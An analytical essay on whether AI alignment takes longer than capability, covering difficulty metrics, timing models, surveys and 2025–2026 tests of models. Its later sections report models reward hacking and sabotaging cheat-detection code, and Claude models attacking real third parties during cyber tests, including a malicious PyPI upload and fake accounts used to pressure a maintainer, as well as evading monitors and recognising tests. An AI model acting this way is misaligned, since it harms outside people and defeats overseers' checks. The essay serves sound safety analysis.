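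Nobody can yet measure g well enough to settle this. Cotra notes that researchers have no established way to test whether increasingly powerful systems would try to undermine human control, and that a better score on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to game the test. This makes it hard to know when a pause has achieved its purpose. Auditors can count the chips a company has moved out of capability research much more easily than they can tell whether its safety researchers are making progress.

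## What it means for alignment to be harder than capability, and how researchers judge it

Whether one extra year, or ten, would be enough to solve alignment depends on how much work remains and how quickly people can do it. Premise 4 of the race argument, that alignment takes longer than capability, is about this timing. But people often call alignment "harder" for reasons that have little to do with how long it takes, so evidence that it is hard may not support premise 4.

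### What "harder" can mean

One task can be harder than another in at least five ways:

- It takes more labour in total.
- It takes more calendar time, and adding people doesn't shorten it.
- It allows fewer attempts.
- It is harder to tell whether an attempt has succeeded.
- It responds less to money.

A task can be harder in one of these ways and easier in another. The Apollo Moon programme took far more labour than mathematicians have spent on P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. *How hard a problem is alignment*, an essay from early 2026, estimates about 3.5 million person-years for Apollo and the rocketry that led up to it, and 3,000 to 6,000 so far for P versus NP. But the US government could speed up Apollo by spending more, and nobody knows how to do that for P versus NP, because few people are able to work on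 it and twice as many might still find nothing.

The number of attempts can matter more than the difficulty of each one. Ten independent attempts with a 30% chance of success each give a 97% chance of succeeding at least once, which is much safer than a single attempt with an 80% chance. MIRI's pessimism depends heavily on alignment being "harder" in the sense that researchers get fewer attempts at it, since *AGI Ruin* allows that human scientists might manage alignment if they could keep retrying.

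Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) compares checking an AI's work to chess, where a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves but a novice can hardly ever spot a grandmaster's. Evan Hubinger describes the same difficulty as a lack of "ground truth". As long as people can read a record of what a model did and see what went wrong, developers can fix the fault and test again. They can't rely on this once the work is too complex for people to follow. In November 2025, Hubinger thought people could still check current models by reading what they did.

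Alignment may be harder than P versus NP in that a solution is harder to check. Mathematicians can check a proposed proof line by line, but a system that passes every test may be aligned or may just be good at passing tests. Suppose half of all candidate training methods produce an aligned system, and a test passes all of these good methods and a fifth of the bad ones. A method that passes then has an 83% chance of being good. If more capable systems learn to fool the test, so that it passes nine-tenths of the bad methods, that chance falls to 53%. This is barely above the 50% chance before testing, although developers may feel reassured by the pass.

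### When alignment would be ready in time

Suppose alignment still needs A researcher-years of work and the field does a of them each year, while human-level AI needs C researcher-years and that field does c of them each year. (A and C are amounts of work here, not dates.) Alignment is ready in time only if

A/a ≤ C/c.

Here is an invented example:

| | Researcher-years needed | Researcher-years done each year | Time needed |
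|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 1,000 | 100 | 10 years |
| Human-level AI | 20,000 | 5,000 | 4 years |

Suppose capability takes 5,000 researchers four years, and alignment needs one-twentieth as much work but has only 100 researchers. Alignment would then take ten years and come six years late. To be ready in time, it would need 250 researchers, or the capability field would have to shrink to 2,000. Yudkowsky predicted in 2001 that Friendliness would take at least ten times fewer programmer-hours than the rest of the AI. Even if he was right about the labour, alignment could still have come too late.

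If alignment and capability research both double in size every year, human-level AI arrives after two and a quarter years and alignment is ready after nearly three and a half, about one year late instead of six. A pause long enough to finish the work is then much easier to imagine. Without a pause, though, the growth hasn't helped, because alignment is still only 40% complete when human-level AI arrives, the same as with no growth. Alignment has to grow faster than capability, which is why *How hard a problem is alignment* proposes more than doubling the field's growth rate, and buying extra time if possible.

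The condition also assumes that people can do the work in any order, but some alignment work may have to wait. Anthropic argued in 2023 that many of the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human level, and that researchers could make little progress on them without such systems. Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 researcher-years in the example require such a system, and that the first one appears after three and a half years. A field of 250 people would finish the other work months before then, but would need another 1.2 years after the system appeared to do the rest. It would finish about eight months late despite having enough people.

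In that case the timing of a delay matters. An eight-month pause at the start would postpone the suitable system and human-level AI equally, so alignment would still be eight months late. If the same pause came after the suitable system appeared, alignment would be solved by the time human-level AI arrived. This is a reason to save some of the delay for later, as Amodei's argument about studying today's models suggests.

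Money may not buy researcher-years at a constant rate either. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* asked machine-learning researchers how much less progress AI would have made over the previous decade with half as much research effort. The median guess was 30% less. With half as much funding, it was 40% less. If the pattern for research effort also holds for increases, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast. Speeding up alignment by the factor of 2.5 that the example requires would then take about six times as many researchers, or 600 people instead of 250.

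Only about 70 people answered each of those questions, and they were guessing about capability. Alignment could respond better to money than capability does, because a small field may have many neglected problems, or worse, because funders find it hard to tell which research is good. If Yudkowsky is right that a billion dollars would produce "mostly noise", then hiring more people would nominally raise a without finishing the work much sooner.

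### A limit that moves

In an essay from early 2025, Carlsmith treats alignment as a limit that moves, whereas the discussion so far has treated it as a task to be completed once. A developer's capability frontier is the most powerful system it has built or deployed so far, and its safety range is the span of capability it can handle safely. The developer has to keep the frontier within that range at all times.

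Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave where toxic slime covers parts of the rock and releases poison gas if touched. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime safely, but only a weak torch to find it with. The lamp represents safety research, the torch represents risk evaluation, and the explorers' ability to stay where they are until the way is clear represents capability restraint. Better safety research doesn't help much if developers can't tell where the risks are.

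Suppose the best system today scores 50 on a capability scale where human-level AI would score 100. The frontier rises by 10 points a year. The upper limit of the safety range is now 60 and rises by 6 points a year.

| Years from now | Capability frontier | Top of safety range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 60 |
| 2.5 | 75 | 75 |
| 5 | 100 | 90 |
| 6.7 | 117 | 100 |

Developers reach human-level AI after five years and learn how to build it safely about 20 months later. They leave the safety range after two and a half years, when their system is still well below human level. To stay inside it, they would have to slow down at that point to 6 points a year, and they would then reach human-level AI after 6.7 years without pausing. If safety mattered only at human level, they could keep their original pace until year five and then pause for 20 months. The total delay is the same in both cases, but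 staying inside the range requires starting it two and a half years earlier.

It also has to begin when the developers may not see the need for it. If they overestimated their safety range by 5 points, they would continue at full speed for 15 months after leaving it. If the problem were hard to solve but easy to check, they would know exactly where the limit was and could at least decide to stop there.

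Aligning the first human-level system would not end the danger, because the range has to stay ahead of the frontier during the takeoff too. If AI made capability research ten times faster but didn't speed up safety research, the frontier would rise by 100 points a year and soon overtake the range. But the moving limit also gives some hope, because developers don't have to know how to align a superintelligence before they build something weaker, provided the weaker system is safe and the range keeps growing.

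Each developer has its own frontier and its own range, so a careful company can stay inside its range while a rival goes beyond its own. Carlsmith notes that developers can raise one another's limits by sharing safety research. He also lists several simplifications. Capability doesn't run along a single line, so a system that is brilliant at mathematics but hopeless at long-term planning has no obvious place on the scale in the table. A developer that could build a system safely might also choose a more dangerous way to build it.

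How much work remains also depends on what would count as solving alignment. *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, another essay by Carlsmith, sets a goal that requires more than safe access to one minimal ability that someone could use to make the world safer, but less than confidence that the methods would work on a system as intelligent as physics allows. People with different goals in mind can agree about every experiment and still give very different values of A. Carlsmith also accepts that people might avoid disaster by never building superintelligent agents, which would take less alignment work but much more restraint.

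### From steam engines to P versus NP

In 2023 Anthropic described three ways the problem could turn out:

- In optimistic scenarios, the methods developers already have are largely sufficient, and advanced AI has very little chance of causing a catastrophe through a safety failure.
- In intermediate scenarios, a catastrophe is possible or even plausible, and preventing it takes a substantial scientific and engineering effort.
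- In pessimistic scenarios, nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

Anthropic considered optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios all plausible. It expected its research to matter most in the intermediate ones, where extra work could change the outcome. It also warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful AI systems exist.

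Chris Olah, also of Anthropic, drew a widely used scale of difficulty that runs from trivial through steam engine, Apollo and P versus NP to impossible. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* divides the same spectrum more finely. The steps on Olah's scale don't all measure the same thing. Apollo took more labour than the steam engine, but P versus NP has so far taken hundreds of times less labour than Apollo and seems to need a new kind of idea. *How hard a problem is alignment* makes the same point, and says that beyond Apollo the scale measures how little extra money and people help.

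The essay tries to put numbers on the scale, using rough estimates from the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT:

| Task | Person-years | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Steam-engine safety | 15,000–30,000 | About 200 years |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | About 3.5 million | About 70 years |
| P versus NP, so far | 3,000–6,000 | 55 years |
| Alignment and AI safety, so far | 3,600–27,000 | 25 years |

The figure for steam engines leaves out the work of making them more powerful, so it is a fairer comparison with alignment. The range for alignment is wide because the chatbots gave different estimates, which sometimes didn't overlap.

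The essay then compares how far the other fields had got after the same amount of labour. People had put 3,600 person-years into steam-engine safety by about 1870. Engineers had safety valves by then, physicists had most of thermodynamics, and the outline of a solution was visible. Rocketry reached 3,600 person-years by 1945, when the best rockets flew 200 miles and blew up, and 27,000 by about 1954, when most informed people would have said a Moon landing was decades or generations away. The essay places alignment between the two. Its guess is that the alignment work is 10–20% done and very unlikely to be finished in time.

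These figures leave a wide range for the work that remains. If 3,600 person-years is 20% of the total, 14,400 remain, which would take a field of 5,000 people about three years. If 27,000 is 10%, 243,000 remain, which would take the same field about 49 years. A commenter on the essay objects that a person-year of research achieves more now than it did in the nineteenth century. The reply is that the 10–20% already allows for this, because it is based mostly on the past five years of progress. But that makes the percentage a judgement about recent research, and the historical comparison does little to support it.

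Researchers disagree more deeply about whether steady work brings a solution closer. Those who consider alignment about as hard as P versus NP tend to think that most research so far has been preliminary at best, and that the field lacks some essential idea. For them, "10% done" has no clear meaning. *How hard a problem is alignment* predicts that alignment will be more like nuclear or air safety, where engineers add precautions until the system is safe enough. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, from January 2025, similarly argues that no single brilliant idea will solve the problem and that developers will need several layers of defence.

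If that is right, more money and people should help alignment a fair amount, since many teams can work on different layers at once. But layers help only if they fail for different reasons. Three independent safeguards that each miss one dangerous act in ten would together miss one in a thousand. If a system that can get past one can get past them all, they would still miss one in ten. An AI system might also search for gaps in its safeguards, which air safety engineers don't usually have to worry about with an aeroplane.

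Hubinger thinks the difficulty of alignment depends on what people can detect. If developers only have to train away faults they can see, he thinks alignment is no harder than building the steam engine, and he expects them to succeed. But he thinks it could well be as hard as the Apollo programme, because researchers have hardly met the difficult version of the problem yet. He is somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as solving P versus NP, though he says it could come close. He is most concerned about training AI on long real-world tasks, such as running a company. These tasks reward gaining resources and power, and could produce a system that only pretends to be aligned. Developers might then have to get a training method right without being able to check the result.

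*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* disputes even the reassuring part of this. In 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle without brakes, which earlier steam machines had never needed, and allegedly drove it into a wall. The post describes a hypothetical engineer who has to build that vehicle knowing that any mistake would be fatal. The engineer could fail even though ordinary tinkering would solve every problem involved. A company could also fail by skipping easy safety work because it feared a competitor would finish first.

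A commenter replies that in the easy case, AI might advance slowly enough for developers to test their methods on weaker systems and find that they still work on stronger ones. If the methods didn't carry over, alignment would have been harder than the steam engine. The disagreement is partly about what counts as difficulty. The post measures difficulty by the work involved and treats the single attempt as a separate danger, while the commenter counts the single attempt as part of the difficulty. The post's point about skipped work holds under either definition, and it is the one that matters most in a race.

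Some researchers have also become more hopeful about how much work is left. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso as saying that models trained on human writing now understand human values "fairly innately". Developers may therefore have less to teach them by trial and error than people once feared. That would lower A, but how much depends on whether understanding those values leads a system to act on them.

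### What AI researchers think

Most of the people quoted so far work on AI risk, but Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in general. In October 2023 they emailed 18,459 working addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 (15%) took part. They paid participants $50 and kept the invitation vague so that people with strong views about AI risk would not be especially likely to reply. They checked for bias and found nothing large enough to change the results much, although researchers with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely as average to take part. The findings appeared in a journal in October 2025.

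Some participants read a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that human values are very hard to specify, and that a capable system will try to preserve itself and gain resources to carry out its task. If its goal leaves out something people care about, the system may sacrifice it completely. Russell compares this to the story of King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Participants then answered questions about how important this problem was, how valuable it was to work on today, and how hard it was compared with other problems in AI.

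In 2023, 36% called it "harder" and another 21% "much harder". Yet participants did not generally think it more valuable to work on than other problems. The breakdown from the previous year, when 738 people replied, shows the contrast clearly. It comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022):

| Compared with other problems in AI | Hardness | Value of working on it today |
|---|---|---|
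| Much less | 5% | 10% |
| Less | 9% | 30% |
| About the same | 29% | 33% |
| More | 31% | 19% |
| Much more | 26% | 8% |

In both 2022 and 2023, 57% of participants called the alignment problem "harder" or "much harder", though fewer chose "much harder" in 2023. Opinion had changed more since 2016, when participants rated the problem less difficult and less important. About a third of the 2016 participants thought it at least as valuable to work on as other problems, compared with 60% in 2022.

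Someone can consistently call a problem hard and doubt the value of working on it now. They might think it is too early to make progress, or that others are better placed to do so. Many participants did care about safety, since 70% of those who answered a broader question in 2023 wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority.

The survey supports premise 4 much less than the 57% suggests, because respondents compared alignment with other problems in AI, not with the whole task of building human-level AI. Suppose that task consists of forty problems that take 500 researcher-years each, for the total of 20,000 in the earlier example. Alignment, at 1,000, would be twice as hard as any one of them but would take only a twentieth as much work as the whole task. A researcher who answered "much harder" could therefore expect alignment to be solved before or after human-level AI is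 built, depending on how many people work on each.

The question also left "hard" undefined, so one respondent may have been thinking of the labour involved and another of how to check the result. Russell's argument is mainly about choosing the right goal. He says little in it about whether training would give a system the goal its developers chose, which both MIRI and Hubinger consider a central difficulty. Small changes in wording can also change this survey's results a great deal. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but the date was 2116 when the question was about every occupation.

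The 2047 date may help explain why so many researchers thought the problem was hard but not especially urgent. With 24 years to go, even the ten years of alignment work in the invented example would leave plenty of time. Someone who now expects human-level AI within two or three years could agree with them about how hard alignment is and still reach a much more worrying conclusion.

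## What tests of current models show about the difficulty of alignment

Since 2025, researchers have deliberately trained models to misbehave and have also studied models whose developers had not intended them to. The results show how easily training goes wrong and how much effort it takes to fix, which gives some indication of how much alignment work remains.

### Bad behaviour that spreads

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks. The sample answers contained security holes that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. The researchers then asked the model a selected set of open-ended questions on unrelated subjects. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, for example that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

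Later studies produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports the effect in three families of open-weight models, and says that training a very small add-on to the network can be enough to cause it. However, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the amount of misbehaviour varies from one test question to another.

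This result supports MIRI's argument that developers can't tell what a model will learn from its training. Before publishing, Betley's team asked other researchers to rate how surprising they would find each item on a list of possible findings, and the researchers rated the real ones as highly surprising.

But the experiment also gives some reason for hope. The team trained another model on the same insecure code, but this time the users had asked for it for a good reason, such as a computer security class. That model did not become broadly misaligned. The first model had apparently learned to act in general like an assistant that would secretly write bad code. If teaching a model one bad trait can bring out others, the same may be true of good traits, and developers might not have to teach each one separately. Yudkowsky wrote on X in February 2025 that he would not have predicted the result,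 and that this possibility made it possibly the best AI news of the year so far.

### Cheating on training tasks

Developers don't normally train models on sabotaged code, but they often reward cheating by accident. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the developers did not intend, such as making a program quit early so that a test appears to pass. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing such tricks. They then trained it on programming tasks, taken from Anthropic's own training, in which the tricks worked.

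Once the model had learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in other ways. When the researchers asked it to work on software for detecting cheating, it tried to weaken the software 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversation but left much of the misbehaviour in programming work.

A simpler remedy worked better. The researchers changed the training instructions to say that cheating was acceptable there. The model still cheated on more than 99% of the tasks, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75–90%. A model that cheats with permission seems not to learn to break rules in general. This remedy takes almost no effort, but developers can use it only if they know or suspect that a task rewards cheating.

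Anthropic reported a similar link in *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (September 2026). Its researchers built a simplified simulation of an attack that OpenAI's agents had made on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. None of eight Claude models attacked the simulated company, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that the researchers had trained to cheat attacked it in 38% of runs.

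The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that every model it has tested for cheating attempted to cheat. The models often did not mention the cheating in their reasoning, and they did not reliably admit it when asked.

### Attacks during cybersecurity tests

The 2026 cybersecurity incidents are harder to dismiss than laboratory results because they had real victims. Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during tests of their hacking skills. Each model had to find hidden data in a simulated network. It was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

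In the worst of the four, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library where most Python programmers get their software. To register, it needed an email address, and to get the email address, it needed a phone number. It tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number, and eventually found a free email service. Fifteen systems installed the package. One of them leaked credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter a security company's database.

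Throughout, the model wrote that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic's researchers showed individual pieces of the evidence to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the history of the task, the copies were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. The model could interpret the evidence correctly but did so less often when that would have meant giving up on the task, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning.

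Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It attacked a real company that had almost the same name as its fictional target, knowing that the company was real but assuming that it was part of the exercise. The researchers replayed the episode with various additions and recorded how often the model went on to do anything at all to the company's system, including just reading pages:

| What the researchers added | Runs in which Opus 4.7 acted on the real system |
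|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing an established business | 67% |
| A notice on the system forbidding access | 23% |
| An instruction to the model forbidding access | 0% |

A clear rule was enough to stop this model. That is encouraging, but somebody has to think of the rule beforehand.

UK AISI had its own incident in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* says the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations. In the most severe case, it submitted malicious code to someone's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's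 incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed this episode to find out whether Mythos 5 would have stopped if it had known more. During long tasks, a model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was real. They then let Mythos 5 continue from the edited summary, using a simulator in place of the internet. In separate runs, they paused the run to ask it about the situation.

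With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would hurt a real person and was outside the task. But the additions did not lower the attack rate. Even with all 16, it attacked in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs.

This experiment bears on the dispute between Soares and Pope about whether a system that understands human values will act on them. Mythos 5 could say that the attack was wrong, but it attacked anyway. The researchers found the same gap in five of the six other models they compared. When a differently worded question asked whether the maintainer was real, the gap was narrower and was clear in only three models, including Mythos 5. The replay was a simulation, so a model that privately suspected it was in one was correct. In the original incident, however, the maintainer was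 real and Mythos 5 still attacked.

None of this looks like a plot against humanity. Anthropic found that the models in its four incidents kept to their assigned tasks and did not hide evidence or work with other agents. Mythos 5's search for money does resemble the behaviour of Omohundro's chess robot. But an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was not single-minded in pursuing its goal. After accidentally making its own task impossible, it tried to abandon the task before it turned to other people's systems, and it tried to give up seven more times during the run.

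### Remedies and newer models

Anthropic had part of a remedy before it released Mythos 5. Its researchers had built training tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. They trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few of these tasks and another without. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable. There was also weak evidence that the tasks made models lazy. Anthropic released the more usable version and now considers this a mistake.

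Later, the researchers took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through its training and finished the training with a wider range of these tasks. They scored biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. The average was 5.2 at the midpoint, 4.1 in the released model and 2.8 in the copy with the extra tasks. Fairly ordinary training therefore removed much of the problem, which suggests that this fault, at least, is not hard to reduce. Anthropic left the remedy out of the released model, but that is better evidence for premise 3, that competition weakens safety, than for premise 4. Even for premise 3 it is only suggestive, because a company without rivals would also want a usable product.

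Newer Claude models behave better. Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise. Anthropic ran its own simulated challenges and counted any severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Here are the results, with each company's older models first:

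| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code (UK AISI) | Took a severely harmful action (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Not reported |

Both sets of tests show a large improvement after Mythos 5, but they differ in how much misbehaviour they still find. Opus 5 scores 1% in one column and 31% in the column for Anthropic's tests, which counted more kinds of harm and used an automated tester that tried to draw out bad behaviour. The figures are therefore better for comparing models within a column than for estimating how often a model would do harm in normal use.

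The three OpenAI models behave worse as they become more capable, as do the Claude models from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues offer one explanation. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not attack, their reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. The other models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. A model that was willing to attack in half of all runs, but had the skill to do it in only one run out of fifty, would attack in 1% of runs. It would look safe until a more skilful version attacked more often.

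In everyday work, failures this serious seem to be extremely rare. After the incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from its own testing, training and other internal work. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and a closer review of those found the same four incidents, across seven runs, and nothing else as severe. That is less than one run in a million. The true number could be higher, because the search relied partly on Claude and an earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four incidents. Most ordinary tasks also give a model no reason to attack anyone, so the record is reassuring about today's models doing ordinary work but much less so about a model under pressure to finish an impossible task.

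### Tests that models can recognise

A model may behave well only because it suspects that researchers are testing its alignment. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was being tested in its reasoning in only 2% of the UK AISI runs. The newer Claude models behaved better, but they also raised this possibility much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

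Some arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model attacks in a fraction t of the runs that it does not recognise as a test, and never attacks in the ones it does recognise. If it recognises a fraction k of the runs, then

measured attack rate = t(1 − k).

Opus 5 had a measured attack rate of 1%. If it recognised half the tests and never attacked in those, its rate when it felt unobserved would be 2%. If it recognised 90%, the rate would be 10%. To match Mythos 5's 60%, it would have to recognise more than 98% of them. The rate when the model feels unobserved could therefore be several times the measured one, but test awareness explains the whole improvement only if the model recognises almost every test. That can't be ruled out, since a model may notice a test without writing so in its reasoning. Opus 5.5 made no attacks in 300 runs, but its rate could still be around 1% even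 if it recognised none of the tests.

Tests can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that believes its surroundings are simulated may think that an attack hurts nobody. In Anthropic's simulated challenges, the newer models did serious harm only after writing, correctly, that the environment was fake. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its UK AISI runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, which makes its 32% figure hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment. Models in the real incidents also wrote, mistakenly, that they were in a simulation.

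A model's biased reasoning can also mislead the systems that monitor it for misbehaviour. One of Anthropic's monitors, itself an AI model, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it could not. The monitor, like Mythos 5, had accepted the claim that everything was simulated. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes tests indicating that models' visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they do.

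### METR's review of Anthropic's risk assessment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines evidence of this kind into a formal argument about danger. It considers it very unlikely that Anthropic's models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, and concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. The report lists several limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow.

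METR reviewed the argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess is that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and are not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

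METR describes the review as relatively lightweight, and it relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although METR says there were no redactions and no conclusions changed.

METR's reason for agreeing matters more than its agreement. If a model is safe because it has sound goals, a more capable model with the same goals should also be safe, but a model that is safe because it can't do much damage loses that safety as it improves. METR later estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

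### From today's models to stronger ones

Some of these findings probably apply to more capable systems. Developers still train models by scoring what they do, so a stronger model can also learn to score well without doing what the developers intended, and it will find more ways to do so. The attack rates are much less likely to carry over, as the jump from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 shows.

These remedies depend on people still being able to recognise the fault. Developers can reward a model for accepting failure only if they know the task was impossible to do honestly, and they can give permission for cheating only if they suspect it is happening. Both conditions hold for most programming tasks today, but they may not hold for a system doing research that its developers can't follow. The same training could then reward a well-hidden cheat. Hubinger also thinks alignment becomes harder than building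 the steam engine at this point.

Tests of weak models may be least informative about deliberate sabotage. UK AISI looked for sabotage of safety research by three Claude models working as coding assistants and found none, but it warned that a sophisticated model might act only when confident of success. In a later round, UK AISI placed models in the middle of sabotage already under way. Mythos Preview, an earlier relative of Mythos 5, actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7. These low rates are evidence against the idea that current models are already working against their developers. But no current model has had a good chance of defeating its developers, so the tests can't show what a model would do if it had one.

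Neither MIRI nor its critics had forecast rates for tests like these, so the results can only be compared with what they had written. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky expected training on outward behaviour to produce the wrong goals, and the spread of cheating into sabotage fits that well. He also expected capable systems to appear aligned while developers were watching. Newer models behave better and suspect tests more often, which is consistent with this prediction. But the results would look the same if developers had made the models better, so they give the prediction little support.

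Some remedies were as simple as changing an instruction, and biased reasoning declined across several generations of Claude before anyone at Anthropic was tracking it closely. Pope and Belrose's views give more reason to expect these results than MIRI's writing does, and the replays of the 2026 incidents are a good example of the repeated experiments they had in mind. But Pope also expected a system that grows steadily more capable to become attached to human values early on, and Mythos 5 behaved far worse than Opus 4.8 despite being more capable.

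Taken together, the tests suggest that known faults are easier to fix than had been thought, but they are much weaker evidence that faults are easier to find. Anthropic's pre-release checks did not reveal that Mythos 5 was capable of anything as serious as attacking real systems, and Anthropic discovered the problem because the model had done so. It could then reproduce the behaviour, study it and train later models that did it less. If a system were strong enough to do irreparable harm, developers would have to discover the problem before the harm occurred. There would be better evidence that they can do this if, before training each new model, they wrote down how it would misbehave and which remedy would work, and were repeatedly right.

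## Whether AI research labour closes or widens the gap

Finding and fixing faults like those of Mythos 5 takes people, time and computing power. If human-level AI is only a few years away, alignment research at its present pace may be much too slow, so several developers hope that AI systems will do a large part of it. The same systems can also do capability research, so premise 4 depends on which kind of research they speed up more.

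### What goes into each kind of research today

There is no good public count of how the leading companies divide their people, money and computing power between alignment and capability. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) lists researcher headcount and the division of computing power among the figures companies should start tracking. METR had planned to verify how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety, but dropped this from its October study partway through, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026).

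The available figures are therefore either assumptions or measurements of something else. For example, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day by mid-August, but it doesn't report how much of that went to safety.

| Figure | Basis | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of computing power for capability research, 5% for safety | Gan's assumption for a model of the race | Any real company's accounts |
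| 3.1 workdays of AI agents' time per human workday at OpenAI in August 2026, and 5.7 by November | Agents' running time, in eight-hour days | How good the work is, and how much of it concerns safety |
| About 30,000 agents working at once at Anthropic in August 2026 | The company's own count | How many of them work on safety |

Even an accurate figure for safety research would overstate the effort that goes into alignment. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models how developers divide their computing power, counts testing and the study of AI systems' internal workings as safety research, along with alignment.

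### The plan to automate alignment research

OpenAI wants to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and points out that such a system could also do alignment research. In September 2026 it announced that it had an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also warned that "we cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace".

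*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI, including Geoffrey Irving, 2026) describes the usual plan for automating alignment research before criticising it. In this plan, developers first build agents that can run alignment experiments, and confirm that these agents are not scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of their own). Each generation of agents then helps to align the next and to gather evidence that it is safe. People hand over more of the research each time, until the agents are better than people at all of it.

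The gap between one generation and the next has to stay small enough for the older agents to align the newer ones. But smaller gaps mean more generations, and each one has to align its successor. If ten generations each had a 95% chance of doing so, the chance that all ten succeeded would be about 60%.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025), Carlsmith gives the main argument for trying. He focuses on an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that safely does every kind of thinking in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building one can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and Carlsmith thinks it is probably much easier. People who could never align a superintelligence by themselves might therefore manage it with an alignment MVP's help.

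Carlsmith also expects any AI capable of taking control to be capable of expert alignment research. If he is right, somebody will probably have a system that can do this research for at least a while before a disaster. They would still have to get it to do the work honestly and well, and most of his essay is about how that could go wrong.

### How much faster alignment would have to go

Take the earlier example, in which alignment is ten years away at present rates and human-level AI is four. Suppose AI makes alignment research x times as fast and capability research y times as fast. Alignment is ready in time only if

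10/x ≤ 4/y, which means x ≥ 2.5y.

AI therefore has to speed up alignment at least 2.5 times as much as capability.

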